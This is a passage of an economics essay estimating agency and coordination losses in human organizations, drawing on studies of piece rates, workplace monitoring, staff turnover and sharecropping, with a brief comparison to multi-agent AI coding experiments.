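# Measuring agency and coordination costs in human organizations

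## What agency and coordination costs are

Organizations produce less than their members could. Part of the shortfall, which economists call agency cost, arises because the members want different things, as when an employee takes less care than the employer would like or a manager spends the company's money on a nicer office. Another part, coordination cost, is the time and output that people lose in fitting their work together, and it would arise even if they all had the same aims. Some writers expect a population of AI copies with shared goals to outperform a human institution of the same size because the copies would escape such costs. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued this for software copies of human brains, and Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* extends the idea to companies staffed entirely by AI. Robin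 Hanson, replying to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs* on Overcoming Bias, thought that sharing values would improve coordination "but perhaps not by much". The gain from escaping these costs can be no larger than what human organizations now lose to them.

### Principals, agents and the parts of agency cost

A principal wants work done, and an agent does the work but may have other aims. In *Theory of the Firm*, the article that defined agency cost, Jensen and Meckling (1976) describe the relationship between principal and agent as a contract in which the principal gives the agent some authority to make decisions. They analyze the case of shareholders and a chief executive. They find the same problem at every level of management, in universities, unions and government bureaus, and even in the writing of their own article, although co-authors have no clear principal and agent.

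Moral hazard occurs when an agent takes less care or effort because others bear part of the result and cannot fully observe the agent. For example, a salesman on a fixed salary might go home at three. In *Why organizations fail*, a survey of organizational economics, Garicano and Rayo (2015) say that dislike of effort is the form economists have studied most. Another form is a manager's wish to run a bigger company, which leads to too much investment. Garicano and Rayo trace incentive problems to hidden information or to promises that nobody can enforce.

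Jensen and Meckling add up three things to get agency cost:

- **Monitoring costs** are what the principal spends to keep the agent in line. They include budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes as well as actual watching.
- **Bonding costs** are what the agent spends to reassure the principal, for instance by promising an outside audit or by accepting limits on what he may decide. Such limits are costly because they also keep him from taking some good opportunities.
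- **Residual loss** is what the remaining divergence costs the principal once both sides have bought all the monitoring and bonding that is worth its price.

Suppose a man owns and runs a firm that would be worth $1,000,000 if he spent none of its money on his own comforts. The first dollar of comforts is worth $1.50 to him, and the value of an extra dollar falls by one cent for every $1,000 he spends. As sole owner he pays the full cost, so he stops at $50,000, where the last dollar spent is worth a dollar to him. The firm is then worth $950,000. Now suppose he sells 40 percent of the shares and stays on as manager. A dollar of comforts costs him only 60 cents, because the new shareholders pay the rest, so he spends $90,000 and the firm's value drops to $910,000.

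Buyers who see this coming will pay 40 percent of $910,000, which is $364,000, and not 40 percent of $950,000. The seller ends up with that cash plus shares worth $546,000, or $910,000 in all, so the whole fall in value lands on him. Jensen and Meckling prove that this holds whenever the market correctly anticipates how the manager will behave. It gives the seller a reason to invite supervision. Suppose an audit costing $5,000 would hold his comforts to $60,000:

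| | Sole owner | Sells 40%, no audit | Sells 40%, with audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on comforts | $50,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of audit | 0 | 0 | $5,000 |
| Value of the firm | $950,000 | $910,000 | $935,000 |
| What the comforts are worth to him | $62,500 | $94,500 | $72,000 |
| Firm and comforts together | $1,012,500 | $1,004,500 | $1,007,000 |

The manager does better with the audit than without it. The audited firm is worth $15,000 less than it was under a sole owner. Monitoring accounts for $5,000 of the difference and residual loss for the other $10,000. If the manager had commissioned the audit himself, the $5,000 would count as a bonding cost instead, and nothing else in the table would change.

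The cost of a manager's comforts is easy to calculate, but Jensen and Meckling think a bigger conflict is that a manager whose share of the company shrinks loses interest in searching for profitable new ventures, because the search takes effort and others collect much of the reward. This makes agency cost hard to measure, since companies keep no record of the ventures their managers never looked for.

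### Conflict, coordination and lack of knowledge

Suppose two rescuers want only to find a lost child. Without a radio, both may search the northern valley and leave the southern one empty. This is a pure coordination cost, so a radio would help them but a bonus would not. Now suppose two rival fishing companies have agreed to limit their catch in a bay. Each can already see every boat the other sends out and knows exactly what overfishing will do, so a radio would not help. If no court will enforce the agreement, each still gains by taking more than its quota. Their problem is a conflict of aims, which is the source of agency cost, although neither company works for the other.

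Economists have a separate theory for the rescuers. Radner (2018) defines a team as a set of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different things and may act on different information. The economist Theodore Groves points out that nobody in the standard team problem needs an incentive, because nobody has a conflicting interest. The remaining question is who should know what, and who should decide what based on that knowledge.

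Losses of this kind can be large. In *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann review laboratory experiments on a game in which each of 14 to 16 players picks a number from 1 to 7. A player earns 0.60, plus 0.20 times the lowest number anyone picked, minus 0.10 times the player's own number. Each player earns 1.30 if everyone picks 7, but only 0.70 if everyone picks 1. Yet over repeated rounds, with players learning only their payoffs after each one, the groups' choices quickly fell to the bottom of the range. Moving up from 1 to 2 costs a player 0.10 for certain and brings in 0.20 only if everyone else has moved up too. The move is therefore worthwhile only if the player thinks it more likely than not that everyone else will make it, and in a group of about fifteen, at least one player usually stays at 1.

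Shared aims would mostly have solved the players' problem, though logic alone doesn't guarantee it. A player who cared about the earnings of all fifteen would weigh a group gain of 3.00 against the same 0.10, and would move up if he saw even slightly more than a one-in-thirty chance that the rest had done so. But if he were certain that somebody would stay at 1, he would stay there too, however much he cared about the others.

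Devetag and Ortmann conclude that such failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Pairs of players reached the best outcome when they played together repeatedly, and in a related two-player game two-way communication eliminated the failure. Brandts and Cooper (2025) treat it as well established that talking to each other or hearing advice from a manager makes the efficient outcome more likely when players share interests and information. Outside the laboratory, talking takes working time. An office that holds enough meetings will avoid most collisions, but the hours spent in meetings are coordination costs, as are the collisions.

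Some losses are neither agency costs nor coordination costs. A programmer working alone who does not know how to fix a fault loses output, and no change in his aims or his colleagues would restore it. Garicano and Rayo divide organizational failures into those where people do not want to act together and those where they do not know how. They include in the second group both the inability to work out an answer and the inability to make oneself understood. These two are worth separating because only the latter disappears when one person does the whole job.

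*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) separates coordination loss from failures of knowledge or skill in an experiment with AI programmers. The researchers wrote pairs of requests for changes to the same software. One program could satisfy both requests, but in the harder set the obvious solution to one broke the obvious solution to the other. A single copy of Claude Opus 4.8, given both requests, succeeded 62 percent of the time. Its failures came from a lack of knowledge or skill, since it had nobody to coordinate with, and nearly all of them went away when the researchers let it check its work against the tests. When two copies worked at the same time, each with one request and neither aware of the other, they satisfied both requests in only 16 percent of cases. The 46-point difference is coordination loss.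 In an easier set, where the two pieces of code only had to fit together at a shared interface, success fell from 86 to 57 percent.

Letting the copies message each other removed only a small part of the difference. Some read their messages too late, and some agreed on a design and then did not follow it. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had found much the same with older models. Pairs built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 could message each other freely but still succeeded about 50 percent less often than one agent doing both jobs. Both teams picked tasks in which the changes were likely to conflict, so neither result is a rate for ordinary programming. The copies' aims were also compatible rather than identical, because each was serving its own request. A copy that reads its messages too late arguably lacks a skill, so the border between the categories is blurred even here.

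Human cases are even harder to classify. Garicano and Rayo discuss the FBI before the attacks of September 11, 2001, when a field agent could pursue his own cases or work with others to find broad patterns. The Bureau was organized around cases. Garicano and Rayo treat what followed as an incentive problem, in which effort drifts toward the task that is easier to reward, but the Bureau also failed to bring scattered information together. No method would show how much of the loss to attribute to each problem.

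### What the loss is measured against

Researchers cannot observe agency costs directly. Depken, Nguyen and Sarkar call them "largely unquantifiable" in *Agency Costs, Executive Compensation, Bonding and Monitoring*. They write a firm's observed value as Q = Q* − AC, where Q* is its value with little or no agency cost and AC is the agency cost. Researchers can get Q from the stock market, but they have to estimate Q* themselves, so every estimate of AC depends on how they estimate Q*.

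Ang, Cole and Lin (2000), in *Agency Costs and Ownership Structure*, used small companies whose manager is the only shareholder as a benchmark, as in the left-hand column of the table above. Depken and colleagues object that a listed company with many scattered shareholders is too different from a private one to compare. They instead estimate the highest value that a listed firm with given characteristics could reach, and count the systematic part of any shortfall as agency cost. The best firms presumably have agency costs too, which makes this estimate too low, but a firm may also trail them because its managers are less able, which makes it too high.

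Whether agency costs count as waste depends on what the firm is compared with. The audited firm in the example, worth $935,000, wastes $15,000 compared with a firm whose manager's aims never conflict with the shareholders'. But it may waste nothing compared with what the best contract the parties could actually sign would achieve, because if no cheaper audit exists, no rearrangement would leave them better off. Jensen and Meckling insist on the second comparison. They argue that calling the firm inefficient because its agency costs are above zero is like comparing a world where iron ore is scarce with one where it is free and concluding that the first is badly run. The economist Harold Demsetz had named this mistake in a 1969 essay, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021). He wanted economists to compare real institutions with each other,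 not with an ideal.

This seems right as advice to a human firm. But a population of copies that really shared one set of aims would correspond to the world in which iron ore is free. Estimating what such copies would gain requires the comparison that Demsetz warned against, and a firm that is perfectly efficient by his standard may still have a good deal to gain when compared with that world.

Even the ideal comparison will miss some of these costs. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), a retrospective on his work, stresses that different forms of organization suit different activities because they differ in how costly they make conflicts of interest. Existing firms have therefore, to some degree, already adopted forms that keep those costs down. Other losses are never recorded. In Jensen and Meckling's model, an owner who must raise outside money typically stops expanding before the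 firm reaches its most valuable size, and the value lost by stopping early does not appear in any accounts or data.

### Transfers, loss shares and the output multiple

A transfer is a gain to one party that equals another's loss, so total output is unchanged. Suppose the buyers in the example had trusted the manager and paid the full $380,000 for their shares. When he raises his spending from $50,000 to $90,000, their shares lose $16,000 in value. His own lose $24,000, but he values the extra comforts at $32,000, so he is $8,000 better off. Half of the buyers' loss is therefore a transfer to him. The other $8,000 is a net loss, because the comforts cost $40,000 and are worth only $32,000 to him. Counting only the fall in the firm's value would put the loss at $40,000, five times too much. Jensen and Meckling call the $40,000 gross agency cost and the $8,000 net agency cost.

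Different losses can be compared by their loss share, L, the fraction of attainable output that an organization loses to a given cause. The organization produces 1 − L of what it could, so removing the loss would multiply its output by 1/(1 − L). This factor is called the output multiple.

| Loss share (L) | Output multiple |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.43 |
| 50% | 2 |

The multiple grows slowly at first and then fast as the loss share rises. Removing a 30 percent loss raises output by 43 percent, but doubling output this way requires a loss share of 50 percent, and a tenfold gain requires 90 percent. The players who slid to the bottom of the number game lost 46 percent of what they could have earned, a multiple of 1.86. For the paired AI programmers on the harder tasks, counting successes as output, the loss share is 74 percent and the multiple is 3.9.

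L has to be adjusted for the benchmarks and transfers discussed above before the division. For the firm that sold shares without an audit, the gross loss is 4.2 percent of the firm's value under a sole owner, while the net loss is 0.8 percent of the combined value of the firm and the comforts. Multiples from separate studies can't be multiplied together, because the same lost hour may be counted in several of them.

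## Shirking, monitoring and staff turnover

Shirking is effort below the level that a worker and an employer would agree on if both could see it. A tree planter who slows down on rocky ground is not shirking, because no employer would pay what it would take to keep him at full speed, but one who slows down when the foreman drives off probably is. Shirking is hard to measure directly because the agreed level is hypothetical and the employer cannot see the actual one. An employer can instead compare output with the time the work should take. In *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)*, Hall, Lazear and Madigan quote an executive of Safelite, the largest American installer of car windshields, who asked what installers did all day if a windshield took an hour and they fitted two and a half in eight hours. Some of the missing time went on driving to customers, which his hour left out, and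 some presumably went on waiting, since the demand for windshields rises and falls with the weather.

Economists look for a firm that changes how it pays or monitors its workers, and compare output before and after. The increase is an estimate of the output previously lost to shirking, as long as nothing else changed at the same time, but usually something else did.

### Paying by the piece

During 1994 and 1995 Safelite moved its installers from an hourly wage to a piece rate of about $20 per windshield. Installers whose piece-rate earnings came to less than roughly $11 an hour were paid that hourly amount instead. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, followed 3,707 installers month by month through the change. After allowing for season and year, he found 36 percent more output per installer under piece rates. This figure is a difference in logarithms, which understates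 large percentage increases, and the final version, Lazear (2000), gives 44 percent.

Only part of Safelite's productivity gain after the switch to piece rates came from people working harder. Under an hourly wage, Lazear argues, everyone has to meet the same minimum and nobody gains by beating it, so fast installers have a reason to work elsewhere. Piece rates keep them and attract more like them. When he compared each installer's output before and after the switch, the gain dropped to 20 percent. Most of the remainder came from a change in who worked there, though the order in which Safelite switched installers over may have contributed. Paid sick leave also fell by almost 60 percent, nearly all of it because of turnover.

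When a fast installer joins Safelite, another employer loses one, so much of the gain from better staff is a transfer between firms. The 20 percent figure is therefore the better estimate of the effect of shirking. It corresponds to a loss share of 17 percent and an output multiple of 1.2.

Lazear thinks the installers were not simply responding to novelty, because the gain grew over the following year, when a novelty effect should have faded. He concedes that slow installers leaving could produce the same pattern. The hourly guarantee also allows a rough estimate of what the extra effort cost the installers. An installer could have kept to his old pace for about his old wage, at least for a while. Those who sped up did so for 9.6 percent more pay on average, so the extra effort presumably cost them less than that. The firm kept about half of the gain.

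Safelite did not choose at random whom to switch first. *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives* (Shearer 2004) avoids this problem with an experiment at a tree-planting firm in British Columbia that normally paid by the tree. Nine planters worked half their days for a piece rate and half for a fixed daily wage, in random order, on the same three blocks of land. They did not know they were in an experiment. To explain the fixed wage, the firm told them it had not yet agreed a price per tree for some of the land. Across 120 planting days, they averaged 1,256 trees a day on piece rates and 1,037 on fixed wages. Weighted by block, the difference was 20 percent, the same as at Safelite.

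The gain varied widely around the average, from 8 percent on one block to 31 percent on another. One planter's daily output rose by 407 trees when he was paid by the tree, and another's by only 15. The sample was nine planters, all of whom had chosen to work for a firm that pays by the tree, so the close agreement with Safelite is partly luck.

Shearer also estimated what fixed wages would cost the firm if it adopted them permanently. In the experiment each tree cost 21.4 cents under fixed wages and 18.6 cents under piece rates. But the fixed wage was higher than it needed to be, because planters would accept less money for an easier day. Allowing for that, he estimated that fixed wages would raise the cost of a tree by only 2.7 percent. The planters' easier days are like the manager's comforts in Jensen and Meckling's model: the firm loses trees, but the planters gain most of what those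 trees were worth. So the fixed wage reduced output by 17 percent but total welfare by very little. The 2.7 percent is therefore the right figure for judging how much better off the planters and the firm could be, while the 17 percent is useful for judging how much more the planters could produce.

### Watching the work

Employers can also monitor workers more closely without changing their pay. Jackson and Schneider (2013), in *Reducing Moral Hazard in Employment Relationships*, studied a chain of eleven American auto-repair shops whose mechanics mostly earned a commission of around 17.6 percent. In three randomly chosen shops, the owner asked mechanics to fill in an inspection checklist for as many cars as they comfortably could and to give the lists to a supervisor every week. The mechanics used the lists on a third of the cars, and revenue rose by 20 percent. When the owner stopped collecting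 the lists, the mechanics stopped using them and revenue returned to its previous level.

The mechanics had little reason to continue, because the extra work was more tedious than usual and paid only slightly better. During the experiment, a mechanic worked 259 extra minutes a week and earned an extra $81, or $18.87 an hour, compared with his usual average of $17.33. The firm took in another $497 per mechanic each week and kept about $360 after paying for labor and parts. Both sides could have come out ahead if the firm had passed on some of this money in return for thorough inspections, but without the lists it could not tell whether the mechanics were doing them.

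Some of the gain had nothing to do with shirking. The published version, *Checklists and Worker Behavior* (Jackson and Schneider, 2015), describes the lists as both a memory aid and a way to monitor. Mechanics replaced more wipers and lights when these were at the top of the list, which suggests that the list directed their attention. Although forgetfulness may explain why the lists worked, it does not explain why the mechanics dropped them. Every mechanic knew that such lists existed, but none used one unless somebody was collecting it.

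The 20 percent may also be higher than a permanent program would achieve. The shops were in a state that does not require safety inspections, so a month of careful checks probably found faults that had accumulated over years.

Conflicting aims are easier to separate from other problems in trucking. A long-haul driver may prefer to drive fast and then take a long break, and he will still arrive on time. If the company owns the truck, it pays for the wasted fuel and the wear. Baker and Hubbard's *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* compares two kinds of on-board computer that trucking companies began to install in the late 1980s. Trip recorders cost about $500 and logged speed, idling and fuel use, but the company got the data only when the driver came back to base. The more expensive kind reported the truck's location in real time and let the dispatcher and the driver exchange messages.

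The trip recorder is useful as evidence about monitoring because its data could be read only after a trip was over. Bowles and Jayadev (2004), in *Guard Labor*, point out that it therefore could not help a dispatcher redirect a truck. It could help only by letting the company reward or punish drivers for how they had driven. Drivers whose trucks had recorders slowed down.

The recorder also helped mechanics maintain the engine. To separate this effect from that of monitoring, Baker and Hubbard compare company drivers with drivers who owned their trucks. Owner-drivers pay for their own fuel and repairs, so a recorder can improve their maintenance, but they have no conflict with an employer for it to correct. Trucks with recorders had better fuel economy, and the difference was larger among company drivers than among owner-drivers. The additional improvement among company drivers comes from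 reducing the conflict between their aims and their employer's.

Before recorders, companies could avoid the problem by hiring drivers who owned their trucks. Such a driver is the residual claimant, who keeps what is left after costs, so he looks after the engine. But he can refuse a return load he doesn't like, and the haggling makes it harder to keep trucks full. Once recorders could discourage bad driving, owner-drivers lost much of their advantage. Their share of American tractor-trailers fell from 14.6 percent in 1987 to 10.1 percent in 1992, and on the longest hauls from 21 to 14 percent. Baker and Hubbard estimate that on-board computers account for between a quarter and a half of the overall fall. On long hauls, where drivers have the most opportunity to speed and rest, the effect persists when they separate better incentives from better dispatching.

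In a companion paper, *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, Baker and Hubbard found that the two functions had opposite effects. Better incentives led shippers to carry more goods in their own trucks, while better dispatching led them to hire outside carriers.

None of this yields a loss share, because the government surveys behind it recorded fuel economy and ownership but not lost output. It does show that agency costs can arise from the arrangement that prevents shirking. Before 1987, a trucking company with careful owner-drivers might have seemed to have no shirking problem, but using owner-drivers led to arguments over return loads.

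### When incentives distort the work

A rise in measured output can overstate what a firm has recovered. One reason is the multitasking problem, economists' name for the drift toward easily rewarded tasks that Garicano and Rayo saw at the FBI. The repair shops provide a good example, because Jackson and Schneider could compare the checklists with seventeen occasions on which a mechanic's commission went up, nearly always by one percentage point:

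| | Monitored checklists | Commission up one point |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Up 20.2% | Up 11.7% |
| Repairs per visit | Up about 9% | Little change |
| Working time per week | Up 259 minutes | Little change |
| Value of repairs recommended | Up more than 40% | No change |
| Kind of repair | Cheap and expensive alike | More expensive ones, fewer cheap ones |

The higher commission led mechanics to sell customers more expensive repairs, but they did not look harder for faults or work longer. If customers did not need those repairs, the extra revenue is a transfer from them to the shop, although it would look like recovered output in the shop's accounts. Customers were no less likely to return within six months, which is somewhat reassuring, but they may never learn that a repair was unnecessary.

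Quality is the usual worry with piece rates. Safelite had a remedy that most firms lack, because a badly fitted windshield tends to break soon and the company knew who had fitted it. The installer had to redo the job on his own time and pay for the glass. Working faster can also reduce output on later days. In *Fixed Wages, Piece Rates, and Intertemporal Productivity*, another study of tree planters in British Columbia, output on piece rates fell by 3 to 5 percent over consecutive days of work, while planters on fixed wages showed no decline.

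Monitoring can distort work too. Belot and Schröder (2016), in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, hired students to identify euro coins and checked some students' work for mistakes. Checking improved accuracy only when the penalties were harsh, but it made the students less punctual whatever the penalty. A tenth of the students stole coins, and checking accuracy did not affect theft.

### Workers who do not need watching

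Many people work properly when nobody is looking. Daniel Nagin and co-authors (2002) ran an experiment at a company whose call centers raised donations. Employees could earn more by reporting pledges that nobody had made, so the company called some donors back to check, and for the experiment it varied how often it did this. Suspicious calls became less common when employees expected more checks, but some employees behaved the same however often the company checked. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023), in *Is This Really Kneaded?*, attribute this to a belief that one ought to behave properly at work.

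Watching such people wastes money and may also annoy them. Friebel and colleagues worked with a German bakery chain of 145 stores, where staff had to record many details of their work, including whether they had smiled at customers. The chain dropped two unpopular checklists in a random half of its stores. Sales in those stores rose by 2.7 percent, with no increase in wasted food or theft, and fewer store managers left. Staff surveys suggest that trust and commitment mattered more than the time saved.

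How can a checklist add 20 percent in a repair shop and cost 2.7 percent in a bakery? Friebel and colleagues offer a simple formula. Let *p* be the chance that something goes wrong, *k* what it costs the firm, and *m* the probability that the checklist catches and fixes it. Let *c* be the time spent on the list and *θ* the loss of goodwill. The list is worth having only if

*m* × *p* × *k* > *c* + *θ*.

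A mechanic who skips an inspection may miss a $300 brake repair, while a baker who skips a line on a form may miss only a doughnut sale. The value of the lists also varied between stores in the chain. Removing them raised sales by 5 percent in the stores that regional managers had predicted would do better without them, but did not raise sales in the others. The company later dropped one of the lists everywhere but brought back the other, which helped staff coordinate production.

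Co-workers can also do some of the monitoring. At Safelite, when a customer complained about an installer's work, the shop sometimes gave the repair to a randomly chosen colleague, who was not paid for it. The colleague knew who had made the mistake, so an installer who caused too many of these repairs could expect the others to press him to improve or resign.

These examples make it risky to apply the 20 percent figure to work in general. It comes from jobs in which one person's output is easy to count, and Lazear thinks the case for piece rates was unusually strong at Safelite. Many employers in such jobs have already switched to piece rates. The tree-planting firm paid fixed wages on fewer than 1 percent of planting days, so it was normally losing almost none of the 17 percent that Shearer measured. The remaining loss is mostly in jobs where output is hard to count. It could be larger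 there, because the employer has fewer remedies, or smaller, because such jobs may attract people who care about the work.

### What it costs when people leave

When someone leaves, the employer has to find and train a replacement, and accept lower output while the new worker learns. In 2025 a little over 3 percent of American employees left or lost their jobs in an average month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and roughly three in five of them quit. That comes to nearly 40 departures a year for every 100 jobs. Heather Boushey and Sarah Jane Glynn reviewed thirty case studies for the Center for American Progress in 2012 and put the typical cost of replacing a worker at about a fifth of annual pay. Multiplying the departure rate by this cost puts turnover at almost 8 percent of the wage bill. This is probably too high, because departures are most common in low-paid jobs, which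 are cheaper to fill.

Safelite's records can be used to check the largest hidden item, the output lost while newcomers learn. About 3.5 percent of installers left each month, or 42 a year for every 100 jobs. Lazear found that a year's experience raised output by about 10 percent, and by about 36 percent for installers on piece rates. If output rises steadily over the first year and then levels off, a newcomer produces on average 5 percent less than an experienced installer during that year, or 16 percent less on the higher figure. With 42 newcomers per 100 jobs, the company loses between 2 and 7 percent of its output. Again, the true loss is probably lower, because some of the apparent learning reflects slow installers quitting, and the people who left were on average less productive to begin with.

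An employer can reduce both turnover and shirking by paying an efficiency wage, a wage higher than it needs to offer to fill the job. In Bowles and Jayadev's model, the employer chooses a wage and a level of monitoring, and the worker then decides how hard to work. Extra effort is unpleasant but makes dismissal less likely. Suppose a job is worth $10,000 more to its holder than the best alternative, and working a bit harder would cut the risk of dismissal from 6 to 4 percent. The extra effort is then worth $200 to the worker. If the job were worth $20,000 more than the alternative, the same effort would be worth $400. The employer gets the most for its money when the last dollar spent on wages produces as much effort as the last dollar spent on monitoring.

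The classic case is the Ford Motor Company, which in January 1914 raised the basic pay of most of its factory workers from about $2.34 for a nine-hour day to $5 for eight hours. In his memoir, *My Life and Work* (1922), Henry Ford called the raise "one of the finest cost cutting moves we ever made". He recalled that the company had been hiring about 53,000 people a year to keep 14,000 jobs filled, whereas in 1915 it hired 6,508.

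Lower turnover cannot have paid for Ford's raise. The company expected the plan to cost about $10 million in the first year, which works out at roughly $215 for each hire it avoided, or about 90 days' pay at the old rate. Ford wrote that 43 percent of the jobs in his factories took no more than a day to learn, and another 36 percent no more than a week. Replacing a man in such a job could not have cost nearly that much. If the raise paid for itself, most of the return must have come from harder work and better attendance. Daniel Raff and Lawrence Summers, in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (1987), concluded that productivity and profits rose significantly.

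It is harder to say how much of that was due to the wage, because the company had only just introduced the moving assembly line, and a recession in 1914 gave workers everywhere a reason to keep their jobs. The higher pay also came with conditions, and Ford increased its monitoring by sending investigators to workers' homes to check that they lived soberly and saved money.

The $10 million was an expense for Ford but mostly a transfer to its workers, so it should not count in full as lost output. In Bowles and Jayadev's model, the lost output is what unemployed people and supervisors could have produced. If every employer pays a premium, no job is better than the others, and workers fear dismissal only because it may leave them unemployed. The model therefore always has some people out of work and others employed to supervise, which keeps everyone else working.

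Conflicting aims account for only part of the cost of turnover. They affect how many people leave, since some quit out of resentment at being watched, as the bakery's store managers seem to have done, and employers dismiss others for shirking. But people also retire, fall ill or follow a spouse to another city, and they would do so even if they shared all of the employer's aims. The cost of each departure depends mainly on how much skill the person takes with them and how long a successor needs to acquire it. Ford had an enormous number of departures in 1913, but each cost little, while a firm of specialists may have few departures and find each one expensive.

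The total cost of turnover is the number of departures times the cost of each, so no fixed percentage can be assigned to either conflicting aims or new workers' lack of skill. If conflicting aims caused half of the departures at Safelite, removing the conflict would halve the 2 to 7 percent of output lost while new installers learn. If new installers could start with the skill of the people they replaced, that loss would disappear however many people left.

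## Sharecropping as a test of divided rewards

The piece-rate studies compare workers who earn nothing for extra output with workers who earn something for it. Sharecropping allows a finer comparison. A sharecropper farms someone else's land and gives the owner a fixed fraction of the crop, often half, so economists can study how output changes as the worker's share rises. A sharecropper also makes more decisions than a windshield installer or a tree planter, including which crops to grow and how much fertilizer to buy.

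### Marshall's argument and two replies

Suppose another day of weeding would add $10 to the value of a crop, and the farmer could earn $6 elsewhere that day. If he owned the land, he would weed, but a tenant who keeps half the crop would get only $5 for weeding, so he would take the other job. Ray's *Land*, a textbook chapter on tenancy, quotes Alfred Marshall, who made this argument in the nineteenth century. Marshall wrote that a tenant on half shares has no interest in applying labor or capital if the total return is "less than twice enough to reward him".

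In general, a tenant who keeps a share *s* of the crop stops working when

*s* × *MP* = *MC*,

where *MP*, the marginal product, is the value of the crop that a little more effort would add, and *MC*, the marginal cost, is what that effort would cost the tenant. The marginal product usually falls as he works more, because he does the most useful jobs first. On half shares he stops while another dollar's worth of effort would still add two dollars of crop. If he paid a fixed rent instead, he would be the residual claimant, *s* would be 1, and he would stop where an owner would.

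In the 1960s the economist Steven Cheung replied that a landlord can set the amount of work in the lease. Marshall's tenant earns more on the land than he could elsewhere, so he will still sign if the landlord demands more work. If the landlord can specify the work and check it cheaply, a sharecropper will work as hard as an owner, and the crop share will only determine how the two divide the proceeds. Allen and Lueck, looking back on the theory after fifty years, trace it to Cheung's 1967 thesis, which used land reform in Taiwan as its main case.

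If landlords can't monitor tenants cheaply, it is puzzling that they don't all charge a fixed rent. Joseph Stiglitz proposed in 1974 that they share the crop because this also shares the risk. If a harvest is equally likely to be worth $1,000 in a good year or $400 in a bad one, a fixed rent of $350 leaves the tenant with $650 or $50. Half shares also cost him $350 on average, but they leave him with $500 or $200, which a poor family may much prefer. A fixed wage would protect him completely but remove his reason to work, so sharecropping is a compromise between insurance and incentives.

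A tenant could in principle get similar protection by renting a smaller plot at a fixed rent and also working for wages. Ray doubts that this is practical, because employers want full-time workers at harvest, just when the tenant's own crop needs him. If Stiglitz is right, sharecroppers leave some weeding undone because the crop share that insures them also weakens their incentive to work. In that case, a reformer who abolished sharecropping without replacing the insurance could make them worse off.

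### Comparing plots and districts

Shaban (1987), in *Testing between Competing Models of Sharecropping*, used records from eight Indian villages where most tenants also owned some land. He compared the plots each household owned with those it sharecropped, so differences in skill or wealth between households could not affect the result. Output per acre was 33 percent higher on the owned plots, and households used 19 to 55 percent more of the main inputs there. But families tended to own better land than they rented. After Shaban controlled for irrigation and soil quality, the output gap fell to 16 percent. Plots rented for a fixed sum did as well as owned ones, as Marshall would have predicted. Shaban concluded that landlords were not effectively enforcing the amount of work.

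The 16 percent estimate could be too low or too high. Farmers improve land they own, so controlling for soil quality may remove part of the real effect. But a family with limited time may neglect its sharecropped plot to work on its own, which makes the gap between the two plots larger than the gain from owning both. Landlords also reduced the incentive problem by sharing the cost of inputs. In one of the villages, more than 90 percent of contracts split both input costs and the crop equally. A tenant who pays half the price of fertilizer and gets half the benefit has the same reason to buy it as an owner, though he still receives only half of what his own labor produces.

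Other comparisons between plots give different estimates of the loss. Deininger, Jin and Yadav (2013), in *Does Sharecropping Affect Productivity and Long-Term Investment?*, estimated it at 25 percent in West Bengal and called that estimate conservative. *Marshall Meets Lewis*, which covers rice plots in Bangladesh, found productivity only about 4 percent lower under sharecropping. That figure measures output from given inputs, so it excludes any output lost because tenants use fewer inputs.

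West Bengal also changed the terms for a great many tenants at once, when a left-wing government elected in 1977 set out to register the state's sharecroppers. A registered tenant could keep the land for life and pass the tenancy to his children, as long as he gave the landlord a quarter of the crop. Banerjee, Gertler and Ghatak (2002), in *Empowerment and Efficiency*, compared rice yields with those in neighboring Bangladesh, which had no such reform and where yields had previously grown at almost the same rate. By 1988–91, yields in West Bengal were about 17 percent higher than expected from the comparison. Sharecroppers farmed only about a quarter of the rice land, so Banerjee and colleagues calculated that sharecroppers' yields had risen by 51 percent, assuming that the reform did nothing for farmers who owned their land. A comparison between districts that registered tenants at different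 speeds gave an estimate of 62 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 15 to 105.

A larger crop share cannot explain all of this increase. In a survey of tenants, the proportion keeping more than half the crop rose only from 17 to 39 percent. The reform also made eviction very difficult, which gave tenants a reason to improve the land but removed a threat that landlords had used to make them work. Bardhan and Mookherjee (2007), in *Land Reform and Farm Productivity in West Bengal*, found from farm records that indirect effects on farms without tenants outweighed the direct effects on tenant farms. If owners gained too, crediting the whole increase to sharecroppers overstates the sharecroppers' gain.

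### The Ugandan experiment

Burchardi, Gulesci and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Hazard*, changed the crop share by itself. They worked with BRAC, a development organization that rented plots of about half an acre in Uganda and sublet them to young women, who also received seeds and some training. In 237 villages, 304 tenants signed contracts to keep half of what they grew. After they signed, BRAC told some of them, chosen by lottery, that they would keep 75 percent. Others still kept half but would also receive cash at harvest, worth about a quarter of a typical crop.

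Every tenant had accepted the same terms before the lottery, so the lottery produced groups that were alike on average. If BRAC had instead advertised some plots at 75 percent, those plots might have attracted abler or more ambitious farmers, and a bigger harvest would have been weak evidence about incentives. No tenant had a reason to quit, because the change could only help her. The researchers did not measure about a quarter of the tenants' crops in the first season, but the share they missed was similar in each group.

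The experiment included cash payments because a larger share of the crop also makes a tenant richer. Being richer could lead her to take more risks or work less, regardless of how much of each extra bag of maize she keeps. She might also work harder out of gratitude for a better deal than she had expected. If wealth or gratitude explained the results, cash should have had a similar effect to the larger share.

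Tenants have a reason to hide part of a crop they must share, so agriculture students inspected the plants shortly before harvest and estimated their yield. In dollars adjusted for local prices, the cash group grew crops worth about $5 more than those of tenants who simply kept half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 75 percent group grew $56 more, an increase of about 60 percent.

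| | Tenants keeping half | Change when tenants kept 75 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of crop | $95 | +$56 |
| Spending on fertilizer | $0.96 | +$1.13 |
| Value of tools owned | $38 | +$11 |
| Unpaid help | 12.5 days a season | +8 days |
| Tenant's own work | 17.1 hours a week | +0.3 hours |
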